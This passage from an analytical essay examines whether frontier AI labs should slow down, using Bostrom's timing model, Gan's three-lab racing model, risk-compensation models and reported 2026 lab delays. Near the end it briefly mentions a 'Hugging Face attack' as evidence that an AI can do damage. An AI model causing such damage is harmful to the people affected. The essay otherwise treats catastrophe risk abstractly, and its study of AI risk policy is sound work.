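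Higher income alone is thus a weak reason to hurry, at least for people who are already comfortable. Cures are a better reason, because an extra year of healthy life is less likely to lose its value in this way. Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk once AI also reduces deaths.

Slowing frontier research doesn't have to delay all of these benefits. The Institute for Progress suggests that if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, policy should steer chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications, and making further research safer. Its example of an application is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Medicine could then keep improving with existing models, but some cures may need more capable models, which would come later. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of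 the proposals, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, but businesses that have switched to the technology may be unable to switch back. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, and typically slowly at first. Faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if that growth also increases the damage a disaster would do. The model is about the use of a technology across the economy, so it supports a careful rollout more directly than it supports slower research.

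In another version of Bostrom's model, the lab tests its AGI before launch and learns from the results. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't improve between tests, a system with a 20 percent risk passes three in a row about half the time, while one with an 80 percent risk does so less than 1 percent of the time. Such tests would catch the worst systems but would barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help because the lab can launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

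### Bostrom's case for short delays

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine changes radically. His paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that medicine developed with it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years. Launching now would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

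Never launching is an extreme alternative, so the more relevant calculation allows a delay. The risk at launch now falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research continues. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5 percent), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (0.07 percent), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

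| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits tend to come when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the initial risk is very high, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero.

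Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does find that reaching AGI sooner than expected would often be better for existing people, but many of the waits in the table are far longer than any lab has offered. If the initial risk is 75 percent and falls by 64 percent a year, about as fast as Gan's safety yield reduces the hazard, the best wait by Bostrom's formula is 3.4 years.

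The death rate he assumes also makes delay look more harmful than it is. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives people an average of 40 years to live, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own daily figure implies about 62 million. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon, so the current death rate is only about 0.76 percent, and the deaths that a short delay would cause depend on that rate. If it stayed constant, the wait of 8 months would become about 11 years. The correct figure is somewhat lower because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but it is still years rather than months.

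In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse counting only the interests of existing people, but that this standpoint may be part of a more plausible view. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early, for example, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it mattered. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

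### How much must a year's delay reduce the risk?

A simpler calculation compares the lives lost through a delay with the lives it can be expected to save. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a fraction f of all deaths, and that a year's delay postpones the whole process by a year. The delay then results in about f × 62 million more deaths. This holds even if the cures spread slowly, because each stage of their spread comes a year later.

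Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. If the delay lowers its probability by Δ, the two sides are equal when

Δ × 8.2 billion = f × 62 million, so Δ ≈ 0.76 percentage points × f.

If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction is 0.38 points, and if it would prevent a tenth, 0.08 points. The inputs are round numbers, but small corrections barely change the results. For example, using 8.3 billion people, which is closer to the 2026 population, lowers the first figure to 0.75. A lower chance that AI arrives safely also reduces f, the expected share of deaths AI would prevent, because an AI that causes a catastrophe wouldn't prevent those deaths.

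The models in which delay works give much larger reductions than this. A year's pause removes 35 points in Gan's main scenario and 23 with the overhang. If the initial risk is 10 percent, a year's delay breaks even at f = 1 by lowering it to about 9.2 percent. If it is only 1 percent, the delay would have to remove three quarters of it. And if safety research achieves nothing, as in the case of a zero yield, the delay costs lives on both sides of the calculation. (A catastrophe might also leave many survivors. If only half of catastrophes caused extinction and the others killed nobody, the delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by twice as much.)

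Counting lives treats every death alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another 15 years on average, and the average person has 40 years left, then counting years of life instead lowers the break-even from 0.76f to about 0.28f points. But if AI would give everyone centuries of good health, an old person who dies just before the cures arrive loses about as much as a young one, and the break-even returns to roughly 0.76f points.

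The calculation also leaves out the benefits AI might bring to people who would have survived the delay anyway. If AI made each year of life twice as good, everyone would lose one year of that improvement in a one-year delay. For a person with 40 years ahead at the higher quality, that is an eightieth of what they would lose to extinction, so the break-even reduction in risk rises by about 1.25 percentage points. Someone who expects larger benefits should require a larger reduction in risk.

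Counting future people, by contrast, strongly favors delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a year's delay would not. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the other existential dangers humanity faces while it waits. By that standard, the harm from a year's delay is one more year of those other dangers, provided that a safe AI would have removed them. At 0.1 percent a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

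## What happens when only one lab slows down?

A delay can benefit the world overall and still leave the lab that delays worse off. Gan's model quantifies this for three identical competing labs, each of which picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff period.

### The hurdle for one more month

Each lab in the model tries to maximise

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

Here e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and H is the accumulated hazard of the whole industry. When all three labs go at the same speed, each contributes a third of H. The term e^(−rT) discounts the future by r = 0.25 percent a month until month T, when the lab reaches the second milestone. B is the business a lab keeps no matter who wins, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan sets Π at three times B.

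A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives compared with its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. If three labs arrive at the same time, each has a 33.3 percent chance. If one arrives a year before the other two, its chance rises to 55 percent, so arriving first helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

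Suppose one of three level labs considers a further month of delay. Let V be the value of a month, the amount by which the industry's accumulated hazard would fall if all three labs took it. The lab weighs these effects:

- Its own delay removes only a third of V, because the other two labs carry on as before.
- It loses 0.25 percent of its expected value to discounting.
- Its chance at the prize falls by about 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that is a loss of 0.05B from a stake of 2B, or 2.5 percent.

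The lab accepts the month's delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V has to be at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle and rounds it to 8.3. If all three labs delayed together, no lab's chance at the prize would change and all of V would count, so the hurdle would be 0.25 percent.

When the value of a delay falls between those two figures, each lab turns it down, even though all of them would be better off if they all took it. If a month's delay is worth 5 percent, a lab that delays alone gains 1.67 percent and gives up 2.75 percent. If all three labs delay, each gains 5 percent and gives up 0.25 percent.

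For N labs the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of everything the industry could win (one half). The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the reasons for racing.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Length of the takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
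| Separate labs, and speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate labs that compete for the prize but count all the hazard they add | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The measured effect of competition for the prize depends on whether it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If labs already count all the hazard they add, removing competition closes only a further 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two is 65 percent. Neither competition nor ignoring part of the hazard produces a fast race alone, because their effects multiply. A lab that counts a third of the hazard it adds behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

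The 8.3 percent follows from how strong Gan made the contest, so it isn't a finding about real labs. Gan set that strength so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their computing power into research, and the hurdle had to match the value of a month at that speed. The 0.75 is more informative. If a month of delay removes as much hazard as Gan assumes, discounting and the shared hazard can't explain why labs would race that fast, so something like the prize must be part of the explanation.

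Adding labs raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent with two labs to 10.6 percent with four when the contest and prize stay the same. Research shares rise from 11 percent to the maximum of 95 percent over the same range. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a similar result depended on labs dividing a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Gan's result assumes that an extra lab adds no hazard at a given speed. If an extra lab does add hazard, research shares can fall as labs enter, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

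### One lab at the coordinated pace

Gan then holds one lab at a low research share and lets the other two choose whatever suits them best.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three labs adopted the low share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

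In every row, one lab's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve as a common rule.

The drop in the restrained lab's own share of the hazard accounts for about 14 of the 18 points of risk reduction in the first row, and its rivals' response accounts for the other 4. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent research, the risk would have been about 61 percent. Even if one lab shut down completely, the risk would not fall below 60 percent while two rivals continued at full speed.

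The restraint that produces those 18 points also cuts the restrained lab's chance at the prize from 33 percent to just over 1 percent, because it reaches the second milestone after 69 months and its rivals after about 20. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected value falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer, while each rival's expected value more than doubles. Under a common rule at the same share, every lab's expected value would more than triple.

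Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. Each rival's chance at the prize rises above a third, which changes its incentives in two opposing ways. An extra month of head start adds most to a lab's chance when that chance is near 50 percent, so a rival whose chance rises from 33 percent gains more from speed than before. But its better chance at the prize also gives it more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful.

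Near the point where all labs are level, caution prevails if

Π / B > N(N − 2).

When one of two labs slows down, the other always slows too. With three labs, a small cut in one lab's speed makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value of the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Gan's prize is exactly three times that value, so a small cut leaves the rivals' speed unchanged, while a large cut makes them slow down somewhat. With four labs the prize would have to be more than eight times that value, and with five more than fifteen times, or the others would speed up. In a crowded industry where several companies have valuable businesses to fall back on, one lab's caution could therefore make the rest less cautious.

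This covers only the financial response. A rival might also take the delay as a warning that the technology is dangerous, or copy the delay to keep its staff. Players in the SAFE/UNSAFE experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move, but that doesn't show competitors would copy a safe one.

### Who gains and who pays for six months

A smaller step is closer to what labs have considered, so suppose one of the three tied labs reaches the second milestone six months late. The figures below follow from Gan's formulas and assume that both rivals stay at 50 percent research.

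The delay multiplies the lab's odds against each rival by about 0.64. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to 24.2 percent, while each rival's rises to 37.9 percent. The lab's stake shrinks from 2B to about 1.73B, a loss of 14 percent, and discounting brings the total loss to 15 percent. The lab breaks even only if the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 70.6 percent.

To arrive six months late, the lab would cut its research share to about 19 percent. That would lower the industry's risk to 71.1 percent, a slightly smaller reduction than the lab needs.

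| | Chance at the prize | Change in expected value if the risk stays at 75% | Change in expected value if the risk falls to 71.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious lab | 33.3% → 24.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Each rival | 33.3% → 37.9% | +7% | +23% |

When only one lab slows down, its rivals benefit even if the delay makes nobody safer, because they win more often. If the delay does make the world safer, they gain 23 percent without doing anything.

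The cautious lab's loss is small because of how Gan set up the model. At 50 percent research, each lab has chosen the speed that suits it best, so a slightly different speed would barely hurt it. A stronger contest would make the loss larger, but the exact loss matters less than the gap between it and the competitors' gain. A lab that slows down for safety could make itself 2 percent worse off and each competitor 23 percent better off.

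**Customers.** By cutting research, the lab frees computing power for its existing models. The share of its computing power that serves customers rises from 45 to about 76 percent, which could mean lower prices or fewer limits on use. Customers wait longer for the lab's next model, but they can buy a rival's in the meantime. Those who depend on one supplier and can't easily switch lose most.

**Investors.** A shareholder in only the cautious lab bears the loss, but one with equal stakes in all three labs gains about 15 percent on average, because the delay lowers the risk and only shifts the prize among the labs. Large funds that own shares in several AI companies may therefore have more reason to welcome a delay than the founders of the company that slows down. Investor pressure is probably strongest on a company about to sell shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points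 out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and advertising a potential market of 30 trillion dollars, when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

Many employees own part of the company, so they share the loss when it slows down. A delay also changes their work. During its delay, Anthropic moved engineers to safety and security, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some people will leave a slower lab for a faster one, and others will join the slower lab because it is careful.

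Many lab employees seem to prefer a slowdown by every lab to one by their own employer alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the request, said that surviving would require coordination (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

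For people outside the industry, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 71.1 percent. They lose very little in exchange, because the lab's rivals still deliver cures and other benefits on time. If the catastrophe meant extinction, the 3.9-point reduction would save about 320 million lives in expectation, so the public's gain would be far larger than anything the lab gives up.

But the public would still face a 71 percent risk. This is one reason some politicians find voluntary delays inadequate. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay, US congressman Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

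### If the danger is lower

All these results assume a 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent risk, again setting the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
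| Hurdle for a racing lab, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Part of the gap that the contest explains, on average | 65% | 44% |
| Risk at which a six-month delay breaks even for one lab | 70.6% | 22.4% |

(The last row isn't in Gan's paper but follows from his formulas.)

The gap between racing and a common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Labs would still do better with a common rule, but the contest is no longer the larger cause of the gap.

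The hurdle is lower when AI is less dangerous because a much weaker contest, where a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, is enough to explain the same race. This doesn't mean that labs find it easier to be careful. If the contest is as strong as in the main scenario and the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a lab that delays six months breaks even only if the risk falls to about 12 percent. It can't achieve that alone, because completely removing its own hazard would still leave the risk at 17 percent. A lab that thinks the danger is moderate and the competition strong therefore has no selfish reason to wait.

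### What the model leaves out

The labs in Gan's model can't change speed along the way, and this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose one lab could pause for a year at the first milestone and then develop at full speed with the computing power it had gained, finishing about five months late. By Gan's formulas, the industry's risk would fall to about 69 percent, and the lab's own expected value would rise by about 8 percent even if its rivals never slowed. So a well-timed delay can benefit the lab that slows down, unlike a constant slow pace. If labs could make such plans, Gan would need to assume a stronger contest to explain why they race at full speed throughout.

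Labs in the model also earn no revenue during the takeoff period. In practice, a slower lab would have more computing power to sell, which would lower the cost of restraint, but it may also lose customers to better models, which would raise that cost. The common rule in the tables is the best one for the companies, but not necessarily for the public. The model also fixes safety spending at 5 percent of each lab's computing power.

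The model also works as intended only when some of its inputs stay within limits. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50 percent research the best choice for a racing lab. The same is true if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard are then enough to push labs past 50 percent. Since the labs start level, the model doesn't show what a lab in the lead should do.

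### Spending a lead

A lab that is six months ahead could wait six months and still be level with its nearest rival. Greenblatt's Plan C relies on this. According to a summary of Greenblatt's plans, the leading company uses its lead for safety work, then quickly hands further work over to AIs, even if the arrangement is somewhat makeshift.

How much the leader loses by slowing down depends on what second place is worth. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins everything, so the leader can give up nearly all of its advantage and still win. In Gan's contest, a lab six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44 percent chance at the prize. If it gives up the whole lead, its chance falls to 33.3 percent and it loses 14 percent of its stake, the same proportion that a level lab loses by falling six months behind. A leader therefore loses little by giving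 up its lead only where finishing narrowly first is as good as finishing far ahead.

How much a leading lab can reduce risk by pausing depends on which models are dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the hazard comes from developing AI and depends only on the most advanced technology. If two firms are level and one stops, the danger stays the same because the other still advances the frontier. If a leader slows down, the frontier advances more slowly until a rival catches up. Suppose a six-month pause at the first milestone lowers a lone lab's risk from 75 to 57 percent, as it does with Gan's safety yield. If only the leader's model is dangerous, a leader six months ahead can achieve that reduction for the world by itself. If the danger comes equally from three labs, the same pause by one of them lowers the total risk only to about 70 percent.

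In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops does so permanently but keeps selling what it has built. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going on, a firm continues whatever its rival does. The case for stopping first is strongest when the risk is so high that neither firm wants to continue alone, because one firm can then end the race by stopping, provided its rival sees it stop. If the rival would rather continue, the firm that stops loses part of its profits and the risk remains.

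Lab leaders have said that whether they slow down depends on what other labs do. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In a June report, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Anthropic also said in the report that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less, according to a summary by Fudan University.

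Anthropic's first commitments fit this reasoning. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which hardly slows a lab down. He left limits on speed to coordination between companies and governments, which he said would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage. The November delay went further. If it set one of Gan's three evenly matched labs back by the full six weeks, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 31 percent. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical piece from Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for so close a race. It adds that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

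Foreign rivals make it harder to use a lead to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury objecting to a pause on the grounds that China won't pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan finds that domestic limits can even raise global risk if they slow the leading country late in the takeoff period, when a follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

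A leader may have more time than its lead suggests, however. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months for the leading country's lead, but estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. The AI Futures Project also expects slower American development to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable research to steal. Domestic competitors that learn from the leader's models would presumably slow down somewhat for the same reason, but this effect is not included in Gan's three-lab model.

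### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some people who worry about AI risk think a careful lab should avoid falling behind. Amodei argues that a company can improve its whole industry by publishing safety methods that others adopt, attracting staff with responsible practices that others copy, and telling the public about the risks. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that it works best for the leader but still works to some extent for other companies. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

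Gan's model does not include this kind of influence, but it can be used to estimate how much would be needed. A lab that drops to the coordinated pace lowers the catastrophe probability to 57 percent. To achieve the same reduction while racing at full speed, it would have to cut the hazard from every lab, including its own, by about 40 percent through its example and research, which is a lot to expect from one company. Matching the benefit of a six-month delay would require a cut of only about 10 percent, which is more plausible.

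The comparison overstates the risk a lab adds by staying in the race if another company would otherwise take its place. If the lab slowed down and its chips, customers and researchers all went to an equally dangerous competitor, the world would be no safer. The comparison understates the risk if the lab's own progress pushes the others to go faster.

The case for staying is stronger if the main danger comes from whichever AI wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful lab's AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, each of its two rivals' would have a 40 percent chance, and only the winner's matters. If all three labs are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 33.3 percent. Now suppose a six-month delay cuts the careful lab's chance of winning to 24.2 percent. Because a careless lab is then more likely to win, the delay lowers the overall risk only if it brings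 the careful lab's own risk below about 12 percent. A smaller reduction would raise the overall risk, even though the careful lab's own AI would be safer.

People may disagree about whether one lab should slow down because they disagree about where the danger comes from. If each lab adds its own hazard, slowing down always helps a little, as long as safety research is productive and rivals don't speed up too much. If only the winner's AI matters, a careful lab should protect its lead unless slowing down would make its own AI much safer. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an AI can do damage without winning anything. It is weaker evidence about which company would cause a catastrophe with far more capable models.

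Mowshowitz objects that a company that races to the frontier to set an example encourages others to race as well as to be careful. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the added caution justifies the added racing. He also argues that if a company can set an example from second place or a tie for first, as Amodei concedes, it doesn't need to lead.

This makes a modest delay easier to defend than either extreme. A lab six months behind is probably close enough for customers, recruits and governments to take it seriously, but one that takes 69 months to make the progress its rivals make in 20 isn't. A lab could also deliberately let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research and give the results away. That would be strong evidence of sincerity, but it would help only if the faster companies used the results.

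One reason to distrust the argument for staying is that companies already have a financial motive to stay. Karpf thinks companies like Anthropic shouldn't be trusted to set their own pace. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's earlier call for a global mechanism to slow AI was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

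A lab's support for a rule that slows every lab is weak evidence that it is sincere about safety, because a leading lab can expect to keep its lead. Delaying alone is better evidence, since the lab risks losing customers and its chance of winning the race. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it isn't always clear when it had a choice.

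## Does better or cheaper safety work make labs race faster?

A lab that stays at the frontier to spread its safety methods expects them to make its rivals safer, but rivals can also use them to go faster. If a new method halves the danger of each step, a rival can take bigger steps at the same risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation. People take more risks when safety improves, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

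### Risk compensation without a race

Even a lab with no competitors has a reason to do this. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, models one lab that chooses how capable to make its AI (C) after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The lab gets C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

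e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. If k = 0, doubling the safety work leads the lab to double capability, and the catastrophe probability stays at 63 percent. If k is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads a cautious lab to go ahead. The table shows this for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3 because the lab can't or doesn't want to go further.

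| Safety work (S) | Catastrophe probability, no limit on capability | Catastrophe probability, capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 58% | 31% |
| 16 | 61% | 17% |

The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

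In the model, the lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when S goes from 2 to 4, even though the risk rises too, so the lab isn't making a mistake. People outside the lab may get much less of the benefit and face the same extra risk.

How much a lab offsets depends on how much the danger was holding it back. A commenter on the essay doubted that labs were holding back much, in which case they would offset little. The author largely agreed but thought this could well change as AI became more dangerous. The pauses and delays of 2026 suggest that this has begun to change.

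Car safety is the best-known test of risk compensation. According to the essay, Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out the safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no compensation. Short studies could miss it, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. Even so, the later results make a full offset look unlikely in ordinary driving. The evidence for a large effect seems strongest in NASCAR, the American stock car series, where going slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning. NASCAR is probably the closer comparison for frontier labs, since they also compete for a prize.

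### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to competing companies in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces their safety-performance tradeoff model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover how to make many AI systems safe with little loss of performance, and they tell every company, but several years later the companies' systems are as dangerous as before.

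In the model, a curve gives the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that takes more risk can achieve higher performance, which helps it win if there is no disaster. A safety advance shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Companies then take more risk for higher performance, and competition can make them take enough to cancel the whole safety gain.

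They can't do so if they have reached a performance boundary, where any further increase is prohibitively expensive. All of a safety advance then goes into lower risk. Reckless companies are more likely to be at the boundary, so a small advance may help most where companies care least about safety. (This assumes that the advance doesn't also help researchers push the boundary outwards.)

Total risk can end up higher than before the advance, but only if the advance improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice.

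Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the equations of a closely related model. A lab buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. B and A are how productive the two kinds of work are, β and α are how well they scale with computing power, and θ is how much harder safety gets as performance rises. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, there are two labs, and if either causes a disaster, neither gets the prize and both lose an amount d.

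An example shows how much of a safety advance the labs give back. Suppose α and β are both ½, θ is 1, and d equals the prize. If each lab makes its best choice given the other's, the odds satisfy

s² × (s − 5) = 6 × (A/B)².

The table doubles A from two starting points.

| | Disaster probability before | After A doubles, if spending stays the same | After A doubles and the labs adjust | Part of the gain lost |
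|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is hard to achieve (A/B = 1) | 29.6% | 16.7% | 27.5% | 84% |
| Safety is easier (A/B = 10) | 16.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 39% |

In the first row, danger kept both labs' performance spending very low before the advance. The advance lets them more than triple it. In the second row, they raise performance spending by 40 percent and cut safety spending by about a quarter. Risk still falls in both rows.

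Cheaper safety work has the same effect. If a subsidy covered three quarters of the price of computing power for safety work, the same spending would buy four times as much. With α = ½, this doubles s, just as doubling A does.

### When a safety advance raises the risk

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) do find cases where total risk rises. They model two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. In one example, where one state is ahead and the two are only mildly hostile, their choices depend on the chance that each use of the most powerful version causes a disaster.

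| Danger per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, then use the cautious version if they draw level | About 4% |
| About 17 to 20% | The leader uses the cautious version and the other waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9 to 10% |
| Just below 17% | Both always use the most powerful version | About 18% |

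The last column follows from the draft's inputs. An advance that cut the danger per use from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall risk from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. A much larger advance that cut the danger per use to 5 percent would bring the overall risk back down to about 5 percent. When the states are more hostile, smaller advances are enough to reduce the overall risk, because the states are already willing to use the most powerful version.

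The risk jumps because the states have only three options. A lab can adjust its speed in small steps, so its response would probably be smoother. The example still shows why the size of an advance matters. A small advance may persuade a cautious developer to go ahead when doing so is still unsafe.

### Subsidies for computing power

Jensen and colleagues mainly study changes in the price of all computing power, including what labs use for performance. If identical labs buy c times as much for both safety and performance, the odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β at ½, doubling both purchases multiplies the odds by 0.71 if θ is 2 and by 1.19 if θ is ½. A higher price leads labs to buy less, so it makes identical labs safer only if θ > α/β.

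A small subsidy for one lab can also reduce safety. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can spend heavily on safety. This assumes the prize has a fixed size. A lab that also wanted higher performance for its own sake would still have a reason to take risks.

Which lab should get a modest subsidy depends on how strongly safety conflicts with performance and how the labs differ. When the conflict is fairly strong, it is better to subsidise the lab that is more productive at performance research, since a bigger lead takes pressure off it. If the conflict is stronger still, it may be best to subsidise neither. Subsidising the lab that takes safety more seriously works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other lab thinks safety is very easy. But if the labs differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be,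 it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because it would then feel less pressure to cut corners, while the more worried lab would cut few anyway.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of inputs, not by proving them. The results suggest that helping a "careful" lab does not always make the world safer.

### How much Gan's labs give back

The next table shows what happens in Gan's three-lab model if a rule raises every lab's safety share above the usual 5 percent and each lab still chooses its own research share. The second column, calculated from his formulas, shows the risk if research shares stayed at 50 percent.

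| Safety share | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would lower the risk by about 29 percentage points if the labs kept their pace. But they speed up, which adds back nearly 8 points, so the risk falls by only 21.4. By then they are using all their computing power for research and safety, leaving none for customers. Real labs need revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

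Labs can also get more from the same safety budget. Gan raises the safety yield and again lets the labs respond.
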